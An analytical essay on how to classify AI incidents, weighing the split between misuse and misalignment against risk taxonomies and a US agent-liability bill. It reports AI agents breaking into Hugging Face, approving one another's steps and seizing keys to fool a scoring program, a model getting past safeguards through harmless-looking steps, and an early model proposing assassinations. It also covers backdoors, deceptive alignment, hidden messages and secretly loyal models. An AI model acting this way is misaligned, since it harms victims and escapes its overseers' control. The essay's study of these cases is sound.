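During an attack, the victim mostly doesn't need to know whether the cause is misuse or an accident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. Whatever the cause, Hugging Face would have had to cut off access, replace the stolen keys and repair the flaws. By the time OpenAI sent the login details it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

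Defenders should also be prepared for attacks without malice to be persistent. The agent in Zhuhai soon gave up on targets that looked unprofitable, but the OpenAI agents kept working on Hugging Face for more than two days because they expected to find something there that they could not get elsewhere. To the target, this looks much like the persistence of a human attacker pursuing a specific victim.

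Knowing who runs the agents is more useful than knowing why they attack, because the operator can stop them at the source. If Hugging Face had known whom to call, OpenAI could have shut down its test as soon as it heard what the agents were doing. Hugging Face would have known if the agents had carried a mark identifying the organisation running them. GTG-1002 would have hidden such a mark, so a defender could learn very little from a missing mark about who was attacking.

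After an attack, the attacker's motive affects what the victim should do. A spy keeps the stolen files and may come back, so the victim has to assume that every copied file is in hostile hands. A laboratory that caused the break-in by accident can help trace the files, hand over its logs and pay for some of the damage. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on its part. Until then it was sensible to assume the worst, because mistaking a spy for a laboratory accident would have been more dangerous than the reverse.

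The opposite mistake could also be dangerous for a government. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. An agency that finds such an intruder in its network may suspect a hostile state. If it retaliates before the laboratory responsible notices that its agents have escaped, it will punish a country that did nothing.

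## The proposal to drop the line between misuse and misalignment

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk of about five minutes based partly on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse, where humans use AIs to do bad things, and misalignment, where AIs decide on their own to do bad things. He suggested that most people working on AI risk don't need to know whether a person ordered an attack. Almost two years later, Hugging Face could contain the July attack without knowing this. Ngo noted that the other speakers at the event disagreed on whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but all of them included misuse and misalignment.

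Ngo's main argument is that an agent given a harmful goal may then take the same steps as one that came up with the goal itself. Someone who misuses a tool has to direct it throughout, but someone who misuses an agent gives it a task to carry out on its own. Ngo therefore thought that the first instruction might be the wrong basis for sorting threats. Krueger had also asked people to stop dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, but for a different reason, that both words hide recklessness and bad incentives.

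### Paired technical problems

Ngo expected that researchers might accept that misuse and misalignment lead to similar threats but still want to work on them separately. He answered that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse by technical means ends up doing much of the work that would prevent misalignment, and he gave several pairs of problems as examples.

| Problem with people | Problem with models | What they share |
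|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what users ask a model to do | Monitoring what the model does | Much of the monitoring infrastructure |
| Backdoors: somebody has planted a hidden trigger in a model | Deceptive alignment: a model behaves well until it switches to a different policy | Certain inputs radically change the model's behaviour |
| Jailbreaks: a person writes a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards | Steganography: models hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text | An input leads a model to do something bad |

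Monitoring is the most convincing example of a measure that addresses both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues keep the two risks apart, yet they include monitoring and access restrictions in their plans for both. If Claude had attacked GTG-1002's targets on its own initiative, Anthropic could have found the same scans and stolen passwords in the same logs. But its analysts would have looked for a different pattern, because a criminal group uses many accounts for one purpose, whereas a misaligned model might misbehave for unrelated customers.

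To detect either a backdoor or deceptive alignment, testers have to search a huge number of possible inputs for the few that change a model's behaviour. But a backdoor's trigger can be a meaningless phrase that no tester would think to try, whereas a deceptive model would more likely respond to signs that nobody is watching, which testers can partly fake. A backdoor also means that someone tampered with the model, so the developer has to find out who did it and which other models they could reach.

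The attack on Hugging Face included a good example of the last pair, although the message was not hidden. One agent had stopped because its instructions did not cover the company, and resumed when another agent posted "GO". No human wrote the message, but it worked much like a jailbreak. The defences may differ, because developers want models to be wary of strangers but to cooperate with other agents on the same job. Redwood Research suggested in 2026 that training agents to work in teams may make them more likely to pick up misaligned aims from one another. A model that distrusted every message would be safer from this, but it would not be much use in a team.

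### Which actor is involved

Ngo also argued that the distinction does little for governance, where the threat depends heavily on the actor. He pointed out that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people often treat these weapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists build one using a published model. A state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so keeping models closed would not stop its weapons programme and could deprive defenders of useful tools. Open-weight models might therefore be a bad idea if terrorists are the main concern and a good one if states are, although both cases are misuse. Misaligned models also pose very different threats depending on whether they are running on one server in the Bahamas, deployed by a company to a million people, or in use throughout a major military.

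These examples show that both categories are broad, but the difference between them can still matter. Suppose a country's military drones surround its parliament. Either way, the actor is the military and the first task is to ground the drones. If a general secretly gave the order, the government can arrest him and perhaps use the same drones again under another commander. But if the software sent the drones without an order, arresting the general won't help, and no commander can safely use them.

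### Testing the "misaligned coalition"

Ngo proposed replacing both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to "grab power" illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, and nobody might know which, but he thought most technical and governance work could proceed without an answer. He had no clear classification of coalitions, but he arranged them by scale. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will spread too widely, while people who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. Ngo associated the first worry with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and he hoped a common frame would keep AI safety from splitting into two camps.

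The hacker in Zhuhai and his agent would make a very small coalition. He set the task and the agent chose the targets, and the owner of a vulnerable server had little reason to care which of them had picked it. It is much less clear that they were trying to grab power, because someone who steals data to sell usually wants money. Control of a stranger's server is a kind of power, but if that is enough, a burglar who gets hold of a house key is also grabbing power, and the definition covers much of ordinary crime. Sabotage fits even less well, since a person who has an agent wreck a hospital's computers out of spite may gain no power. Even Ngo's own example of biological weapons does not fit neatly, because some terrorists want to kill people and have no plan to rule them.

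GTG-1002 fits the power part of the definition better, as stolen intelligence can make a state more powerful. But many governments spy and regard their own spying as legitimate, so people will disagree about whether this power grab was illegitimate. It is also unclear whether Claude belonged to the coalition. A copy that believed it was testing a client's network was not attempting to grab power, but one that realized the story was false and carried on looks more like a member. Membership therefore depends on what the model knew, which also separates a mistake from misalignment.

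The Hugging Face attack fits Ngo's remark that nobody might know who is in charge. The agents approved one another's steps, and they seem to have taken machines and keys mainly to fool a scoring program. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the argument that misaligned agents will seek power, notes that definitions of misalignment share the idea that an agent's goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable from a human perspective. By that standard, it would not be surprising if agents were misaligned to some degree. The argument that misalignment leads to catastrophe needs a much stronger assumption, for instance that agents care far less than they should about whether they disempower humans. The agents at Hugging Face were clearly misaligned in the first sense, but the attack is much weaker evidence for the stronger assumption.

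OpenAI's staff are also hard to place. They ran the agents, but it would be odd to call them members of a coalition whose attack they neither wanted nor knew about. If they are not members, the category doesn't cover the negligence that California alleges.

Replacing "grab power" with something like "gain access or cause damage without permission" would make the definition cover theft, sabotage and all three incidents, but it would then be close to what security staff already mean by an attacker. Ngo was discussing threats from AGI, though, and probably did not have the theft of customer records in mind.

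### Secret loyalties

A coup fits the proposal much better. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the risk of a small group, or even one person, using advanced AI to seize power over a country. In one scenario, a chief executive orders his company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually the armed forces depend on systems that will obey him.

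Google DeepMind defines both misuse and misalignment as involving harm against the developer's intent, which doesn't fit this case well because the culprit runs the developer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "bad principal problem", in which better alignment makes things worse because the party the system is aligned with wants to misuse it. For Ngo it is a misaligned coalition, and an inspector who finds a hidden agenda in a military system should stop its deployment before working out whether the agenda came from the chief executive or the model.

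The forum post that introduced the coup report, *AI-enabled coups*, supports much of this. It describes coups and AI takeovers as having "pretty similar threat models" and lists measures that help against both, such as auditing models for secret loyalties, monitoring what AI systems do and stopping insiders from tampering with training. Yet it keeps human and AI takeovers separate, partly for a tactical reason. Without strong evidence of misalignment, governments may refuse to slow AI development over that risk, but the prospect of a coup might persuade them. Someone who doubts that models will ever have aims of their own can still fear that a chief executive will use them to seize power. A merged category would make this argument harder to state.

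More recent writing also still uses the old categories. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about how AI could lead to very bad outcomes, lists catastrophic misuse, catastrophic misalignment and the concentration of power separately, though it notes that they are not mutually exclusive.

### How alignment can make misuse easier

The best reason to keep the line between misuse and misalignment is that work to reduce one risk may increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a dilemma about AGI, which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal it could have. An aligned AGI would give enormous power to whoever it is aligned with, and no human can plausibly be trusted with that much.

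A plan with many steps needs a system that reliably carries them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal's plan has 50 steps, all of which must go as he intends. If the system follows his intentions 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 per cent. If training raises the figure to 99.5 per cent, the plan succeeds about 78 per cent of the time. The same training helps every honest user with a long task, which is why developers want it. A more honest Claude would also have spared GTG-1002 the work of checking its reports.

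Several well-known techniques have this side effect, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung:

- **Learning from feedback.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI uses a model's judgements in place of most of the human ones. Both usually aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make dangerous instructions more useful. Harmlessness works against this, but a small amount of further training can remove it cheaply.
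- **Representation engineering.** Researchers locate the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen it. They can also weaken it. For now, this requires access to the model's internals, which developers have, as does anyone with a copy of an open-weight model.
- **Corrigibility.** A corrigible system lets people correct its goals. This is a safety feature as long as the right people do the correcting, but whoever takes control of the system can redirect it to goals of their own.

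The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged part of the problem themselves, writing that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

An early version of GPT-4 shows how much depends on whose wishes a model follows. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to users and only later to be harmless. A tester of the version in between posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. The model was, in a sense, well aligned with its user but not with its developer, and nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release it in that state.

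Guest and colleagues therefore think that aligning a model with its developer protects against misuse by users, since a model that does what a decent developer wants will refuse to help criminals. This is the main reply to the tradeoff, and it works as long as the developer is decent and keeps control of the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this situation is stable, because users keep finding jailbreaks, thieves may steal a model's parameters, and a government could force the designers to retrain it.

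They also allow for several exceptions. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, so it blocks jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to steer the model. At least in theory, a misuser could not use a system to harm anyone if it were aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally. Under static alignment, a system keeps its original goals even if its owner's wishes change. A malicious owner would find it harder to use for a long plan, but an honest owner who changed his mind would have a misaligned system. Some policies plausibly reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as slowing down races between developers, having outsiders assess a model before release and requiring companies to know who their customers are.

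Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", and they look at only a few techniques. They also do not want to give up on alignment, which may be worth the added risk of misuse. But judging whether it is requires separate estimates of the risks from misuse and misalignment. A developer that aimed only to reduce the number of misaligned coalitions would not know whether to make its next model more obedient or more willing to refuse.

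### Where a merged category helps

Ngo's proposal works best for people responding to an attack in progress, since they have to shut the intruder out whoever sent it, as Hugging Face did. It also works well for much of the preparation for attacks, such as installing patches.

The developer needs the distinction sooner, because it has to decide what to shut off. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, which makes sense when customers are misusing the model. If the fault had been in the model, a ban would have left the same model running for everyone else. Withdrawing a model because of one criminal would take it away from thousands of honest customers, and the criminal could switch to a competitor's model.

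*Alignment is not all you need* describes the view that existing measures, such as those against bioterrorism, can deal with most misuse if societies also become more resilient, but that misalignment remains unsolved after years of research. Someone who holds this view would want separate budgets for the two problems, since progress on the easier one could hide a lack of progress on the harder one.

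Courts can do without the distinction in some cases, such as California's claims against OpenAI, but criminal punishment commonly depends on what a person intended or knew. A defender can reasonably assume that nobody may know who is in charge of an agent, but the thief who left his agent running overnight could use the same assumption as a defence in court.

Guest and colleagues recommend criminal sanctions to deter misuse. The threat of prison can deter a would-be thief, although it might also lead him to hide better. A laboratory that never intended an attack has no plan to abandon, so the threat of liability can only make it take more care, such as paying someone to watch its agents.

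## Classifying an incident by several attributes instead of one cause

Ngo wanted to merge two categories. Another way to repair the classification is to record several facts about each incident, such as who acted and whether they meant harm, instead of a single cause. Two schemes of this kind are detailed enough to test on the cases described so far, although neither was designed for attacks by agents.

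### Entity, intent and timing

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks, maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for existing frameworks that classify AI risks and extracted each risk as originally presented (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The first version had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The latest, Version 4, came out in December 2025 and has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

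Some of those frameworks were about causes and others about harms, so the researchers made a taxonomy for each. The causal taxonomy has three attributes with three values each:

- **Entity:** "Human" if a human decision or action causes the risk, "AI" if a decision or action by an AI system does, and "Other" if the risk comes from the interaction of the two or the cause is unclear.
- **Intent:** "Intentional" if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, "Unintentional" if it is an unexpected one, and "Other" if the description doesn't make this clear or covers both.
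- **Timing:** "Pre-deployment", "Post-deployment", or "Other" if the risk spans both or the time is unclear. Deployment begins when end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

Each risk gets one value per attribute, which allows 27 combinations. The most common combination (human, intentional and post-deployment) covers 18 per cent of the risks and roughly matches misuse in the older scheme. Another 14 per cent are classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, which is close to the older accident category. Structural risk has no equivalent, because none of the values refers to incentives. Competition between developers appears only in the other taxonomy, among the harms.

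### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Slattery and colleagues adapted their causal taxonomy from one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and whether someone had made them dangerous on purpose. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, objected that Yampolskiy assumed a system's creators share a single intention. If several systems built for different purposes cause harm together, there may be no single intention behind it.

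Their own taxonomy is based on accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified and whether they acted deliberately. It covers only "societal-scale" harm, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. A classifier works through up to five questions and stops at the first "no":

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
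2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, worse than expected.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Are they primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If they are, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

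Type 1 is the closest to structural risk. Critch and Russell's real example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. They illustrate Type 4 with an invented company whose automated testing learns to create problems between users that only the company's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. Type 1 calls for a regulator that can monitor interactions among many systems, while Type 4 calls for audits and industry standards that a company can't ignore.

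The tree borrows from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail. Every societal-scale harm therefore has a place in the tree. Critch and Russell admit that covering every harm isn't enough to make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover them all. A useful taxonomy has to reveal new risks or point to helpful interventions.

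### Four cases under both schemes

The table applies both schemes to three real cases and to the invented case in which a thief told an agent to steal a furniture chain's records and the agent also disabled a clinic's booking system. The invented case represents a run that exceeds a malicious instruction. None of the four harms was societal in scale, so the last column does not apply that condition. A question mark means the value is doubtful.

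| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing | Critch and Russell's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Human? | Intentional | Post-deployment | Type 6, state weaponization? |
| exploit_agent | Human? | Intentional | Post-deployment | Type 5, criminal weaponization? |
| Furniture-chain theft | Other? | Other? | Post-deployment | Type 5, criminal weaponization? |
| Hugging Face intrusion | AI? | Intentional? | Pre-deployment? | Type 2, bigger than expected? |

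Eleven of the sixteen values are doubtful, including every one for "entity". In the espionage campaign, people picked the victims and approved the major moves, while Claude did most of the work in between. A note to the causal taxonomy explains "entity" as the main cause of the risk, which favours "human". But the paper's definition of "Other" includes harm from human-AI interaction "rather than either agent alone", which describes the campaign better. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's web page, defines "Other" only as "some other reason or ambiguous". Two careful coders could therefore disagree if one used the paper and the other used the same team's web page.

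The choice is harder for exploit_agent, which launched attacks without asking for approval, though a person had built it to do so. "Other" fits the theft, which combined the thief's goal with the agent's detour, but a coder who holds the thief responsible for everything would choose "Human". At Hugging Face, the agents chose the target and broke in, but a coder who agreed with California might still choose "Human" because of how OpenAI ran its tests.

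Using "Other" more often would avoid the false choice but lose information. About a fifth of the coded risks already have this value for "entity", including some whose sources never specified a cause, and the espionage campaign would be grouped with them. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, has no "Other" value. It uses the same three attributes with only two values each, so a coder has to attribute every incident to either a human or an AI system.

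"Intent" is doubtful for a different reason. Its definition mentions a goal but not whose goal. This doesn't matter for the espionage campaign or exploit_agent, since people wanted those attacks. At Hugging Face, the agents expected to get in, but OpenAI did not expect them to. "AI, intentional" and "human, unintentional" are both accurate, but the first draws attention to how OpenAI trained its models and the second to how it supervised them. In the theft, the thief wanted the records but would have forbidden the damage to the clinic. The coding rule is to choose "Other" when a risk fits two values, but a coder who looked mainly at the stolen records would choose "intentional".

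The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had no end users, so its part in the attack was pre-deployment. But if GPT-5.6 Sol already had customers, its smaller part was post-deployment, and the timing of the whole incident becomes "Other". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the causal taxonomy to reported incidents, classified only 2 per cent of them as "Pre-deployment". That value is useful here because it shows a regulator that rules starting at release would have come too late.

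### Who counts as the creator

It can be hard to tell which of Critch and Russell's types an incident belongs to, mainly because an agent can have more than one creator. If GTG-1002 created the attack system, and Anthropic is right that the Chinese state sponsored the group, the espionage campaign is Type 6. If Anthropic is the creator, the campaign is Type 4, "willful indifference", because Anthropic expects its technology to have a major impact and carry serious risks but did not intend anyone harm. That is an odd label for a company that trained its model to refuse such work and banned the attackers, but none of the five questions that determine the type is about precautions.

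The classification of exploit_agent depends on whether its builder worked for a government. It also used several models, so someone asking who created those models might find no unified group and stop at Type 1. The thief created neither the model nor the agent, but he probably belongs under Type 5, because Critch and Russell include people who repurpose a system, for instance by making delivery drones carry explosives. Since their fourth question is whether the creators meant to harm "anyone", his wish to rob the furniture chain is enough for a "yes", and the clinic's losses then count as criminal weaponization too.

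The Hugging Face intrusion could be Type 2, 3 or 4 in Critch and Russell's classification. They give "a lab leak" as an example of Type 2, which seems to fit a research model that escaped from a test. The intrusion was Type 3 if OpenAI expected the model to have a major impact but no substantial risk, and Type 4 if it expected the risk and went ahead. California calls the attack foreseeable, which is a claim about what OpenAI should have expected, but Critch and Russell's questions concern only what the creators did expect. An incident caused by negligence can therefore get the same type as one caused by bad luck, although Krueger objected to the word "accident" because it hides this difference.

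### Coding each step separately

Coding each step of an incident separately would remove some of these difficulties. In the theft, the break-in at the company would be coded "intentional" and the damage to the clinic "unintentional", so one word would not have to describe the whole incident. In the espionage campaign, an investigator could code the choice of targets as human, the scanning as mostly AI, and the decision before each break-in as human. This would show how few human decisions the campaign needed and where somebody could have interrupted it.

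Coding each step of an incident separately still forces a false choice between intentional and unintentional within a step. When the thief's agent plants malicious code in a free program, it does so on purpose and against his instructions. The step is intentional if we ask about the agent and unintentional if we ask about the thief. Even the ordinary scanning in the espionage campaign involved both a human goal and a choice by Claude. The coder therefore needs to record separately, for each step, what the operator wanted, what the developer wanted and what the agent expected to happen. For the planted code, the entries would be "forbade it", "forbade it" and "expected it". All three are true, and together they explain why arresting the thief would not fix the agent.

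Even this would leave out failures to act. A log of the Hugging Face attack has thousands of entries for the agents' actions but none for the monitoring that OpenAI failed to apply. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a method from aviation that covers such omissions, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It sorts causes into four levels, all of which can apply to the same incident: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions and the unsafe acts themselves. At Hugging Face the unsafe act was the break-in, and one precondition was a test full of impossible tasks. Running that test without the available monitors would come under unsafe supervision. Pressure to keep up with competitors would be an organisational influence, if California can prove that it existed.

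### Schemes that let causes combine

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also gives organisations their own category. It names four proximate causes: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks such as a poor safety culture, and rogue AIs that people fail to control. This fits the Hugging Face attack better, because OpenAI's carelessness and its agents' misbehaviour fall into separate categories. An agent that exceeds a criminal's instructions would still fall under two of the causes at once.

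In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) keep misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as the main causes. They add "amplifiers" that make all three worse, including races between developers, accidents and corporate indifference. They expect most real cases to be combinations, and they accept that misuse can enable misalignment, for example when someone corrupts a model's training. The connection is simpler in the theft, where the thief gave an agent a goal and internet access, and the agent found a harmful way to reach the goal that he had not wanted. Their definitions do not quite cover this case, because they write that misalignment risks occur "despite good human intentions", and the thief did not have good intentions.

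Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, designed a taxonomy specifically for agents. The first version came out in April 2025 and relied largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* explains the revision of June 2026, which added seven ways for an agent to fail:

- An attacker hides instructions in a tool or template that the agent uses.
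- Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal.
- A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have.
- An image or a screen contains instructions that people don't notice.
- False information early in a session distorts the agent's later decisions.
- An attacker abuses the protocols that connect agents to tools and plugins.
- The agent reveals its internal design, which helps an attacker plan the next move.

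Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision. Open source agent software had spread faster than security researchers were prepared for, and an audit of OpenClaw soon after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, had become widespread, and related software had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into ordinary use. Finally, the team had spent a year attacking real agents, and the results confirmed some of its predictions and refuted others.

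All seven additions concern an outsider who turns an agent against the people who deployed it, or prepares to. GTG-1002 had deployed its own agents, so the taxonomy describes its role poorly, though it describes methods better. Microsoft's team often got past human approval with a series of steps that each looked harmless, much as GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards. At Hugging Face, an agent accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation, which closely resembled the problem with false permissions, except that no outsider had compromised either agent.

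### Disagreement between coders

Finer coding requires more judgements, and coders can disagree about each one. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, and they have not formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same values. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts independently classified 10 incidents under five taxonomies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the European Union's AI Act.

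The pilot also covered the causal taxonomy. All eight language models matched the experts' final, agreed answers on causes considerably more often than the experts had matched each other beforehand. This is encouraging for automating the work, but it also implies that the experts disagreed fairly often. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because an answer that two people reach through discussion may be easier to match than either one's first impression. The pilot was also very small, with only 10 incidents.

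The more judgements two coders have to make about an incident, the less likely they are to agree on all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that they agree on any one value 80 per cent of the time, regardless of whether they agree on the other values. They will agree on all three attributes of an incident about 51 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>3</sup>). If they code the three attributes separately for each of five steps, they each make 15 judgements and will agree on all of them about 4 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a single step may be easier to judge, but not if the coders also disagree about where one step ends and the next begins.

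A database can at least record which classifications are uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy of technical failures that labels each entry "known" or "potential", which would preserve the question marks in the table above. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that future coders could score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one.

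### Counting incidents and steps

Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single AI incident begins and ends. This is hard to answer for the Hugging Face incident, which might have begun with the intrusion in July or with the first warning signs in May. A coder who dates the start to May will record more human decisions than one who dates it to July.

Counting steps can also distort the totals. Suppose a database holds ten simple frauds with one human step each and one agent attack with 30 AI steps. AI is the main actor in 1 of the 11 incidents (9 per cent) but in 30 of the 40 steps (75 per cent). The editors could give every incident the same total weight, but they would have to do this from the start and explain it to everyone who used the figures.

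Incident figures are difficult to compare over time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the techniques of the early 2010s would now put most incidents under "other", but if the editors keep revising it, they can no longer compare new figures with old ones. Figures from different databases are also difficult to compare. The AI Incident Tracker tagged 51 per cent of incidents as intentional, while the AI Risk Repository classes 35 per cent of risks that way. The Repository counts how often people write about a risk, whereas the tracker counts reported incidents, many of them deepfake videos, so the gap does not show that experts underestimate malice.

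Detailed coding also takes time and evidence. In 2024 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, had classifications for 214 incidents under one prominent taxonomy of harm, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Coding by step would take much longer, and the editors would have only news reports for most attacks. Even for the espionage campaign, one of the best-documented cases, only Anthropic has the full logs.

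### From a description to a duty

Even perfect coding of an incident would not establish who must prevent the next one. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI systems' actions with technical standards. For the espionage campaign, coded as "human", a regulator following this advice would require training for the spies, even though the safeguards that failed were technical and belonged to Anthropic.

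Critch and Russell's scheme comes closer because it is about accountability, but all five of its questions concern the creators, so the answers cannot identify a company that should have patched its software or a customer who should have protected a stolen key.

Laws can assign a duty without a complete account of the causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadlines in the European Union's AI Act depend on the harm: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Neither law's deadlines depend on whether the coders agree about "entity". However, a duty to prevent an incident, unlike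 these duties to report one, requires deciding which party could have stopped it and at what cost.

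## A US bill that puts duties on both operators and developers

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill about who is liable when an AI agent hacks something. It would place one duty on an agent's operator and another on its developer. Under the main US hacking law, it is hard to hold either liable unless someone intended the break-in.

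### A hacking law written for people

The best-known offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 involve intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. One of them covers people who cause damage recklessly, but the access must still be intentional. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under the Act. GTG-1002's operators clearly had the necessary intent, since they chose their victims and approved the break-ins. OpenAI probably did not, because although it started the agents that entered Hugging Face's servers, no evidence shows that anyone at the company wanted them to go there. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that intent is hard to attribute to a company that did not know its agent was breaking into systems.

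Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning alongside a possible example, a fake tip that Anthropic says its models sent to the police during testing.

The gap arises because the law does not treat an AI agent as a person. If an employee breaks into a rival's server to finish an assignment, he has committed a crime, and his employer may have to pay for harm he did in the course of his work. An agent that does the same thing has committed no crime, so the employer has no employee's wrongdoing to answer for.

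American agency law doesn't fill the gap, although it helps victims in other ways. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright concludes that a company cannot excuse itself by claiming that its agent acted on its own. That conclusion is persuasive when an agent has placed an order or misinformed a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a passenger. But if an agent is only an instrument, the only intent that matters in a hacking case is the company's, and the company may not have intended any hacking.

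The August 2026 appeals ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes a shopping agent, concerned agents acting for users. A customer who tells an agent to shop on Amazon intends the visit, and the two companies can argue about whether the customer's permission is enough. The problem at Hugging Face was different because nobody gave the agents there such an instruction.

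### What the senators propose

According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

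Neither test depends on who intended the break-in. An operator has to know that it is running an agent, but not that the agent is inside somebody else's network. A developer only needs to have reason to know what the agent can do, even if the developer could not have predicted the particular attack.

The word "recklessly" in the operator's test might describe the agent or the person running it. If the agent's recklessness counts, a court would have to decide whether the model knew of the risk, which is as difficult here as it is in Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes. The operator could then be liable even after taking considerable care. Hawley seems to mean the operator's recklessness. He wrote in the Washington Post on 29 September that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations,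 Liability Rules*.

The bill's test for developers is wider than the one Hawley outlined two days before the announcement. He had proposed liability for developers who design agents recklessly, and criminal charges for those who know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The words "had reason to know" also cover developers who did not know but should have, a standard closer to negligence. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time".

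The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stressed competition with China at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had never passed a federal AI law and by mid-October was out of session until after the November elections. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if the bill passed. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

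### The two tests applied to the cases

If the bill had been in force, it would have changed the legal position most for OpenAI and least for the spies and criminals. (It could not lead to criminal punishment for any of these incidents now, because the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.)

| Case | Would the operator be liable? | Would the developer be liable? |
|---|---|---|
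| Espionage campaign | Yes, as under existing law | Only if Anthropic's safeguards were unreasonable |
| Zhuhai attacks | Yes, as under existing law | Quite possibly, because DeepSeek's controls were weak |
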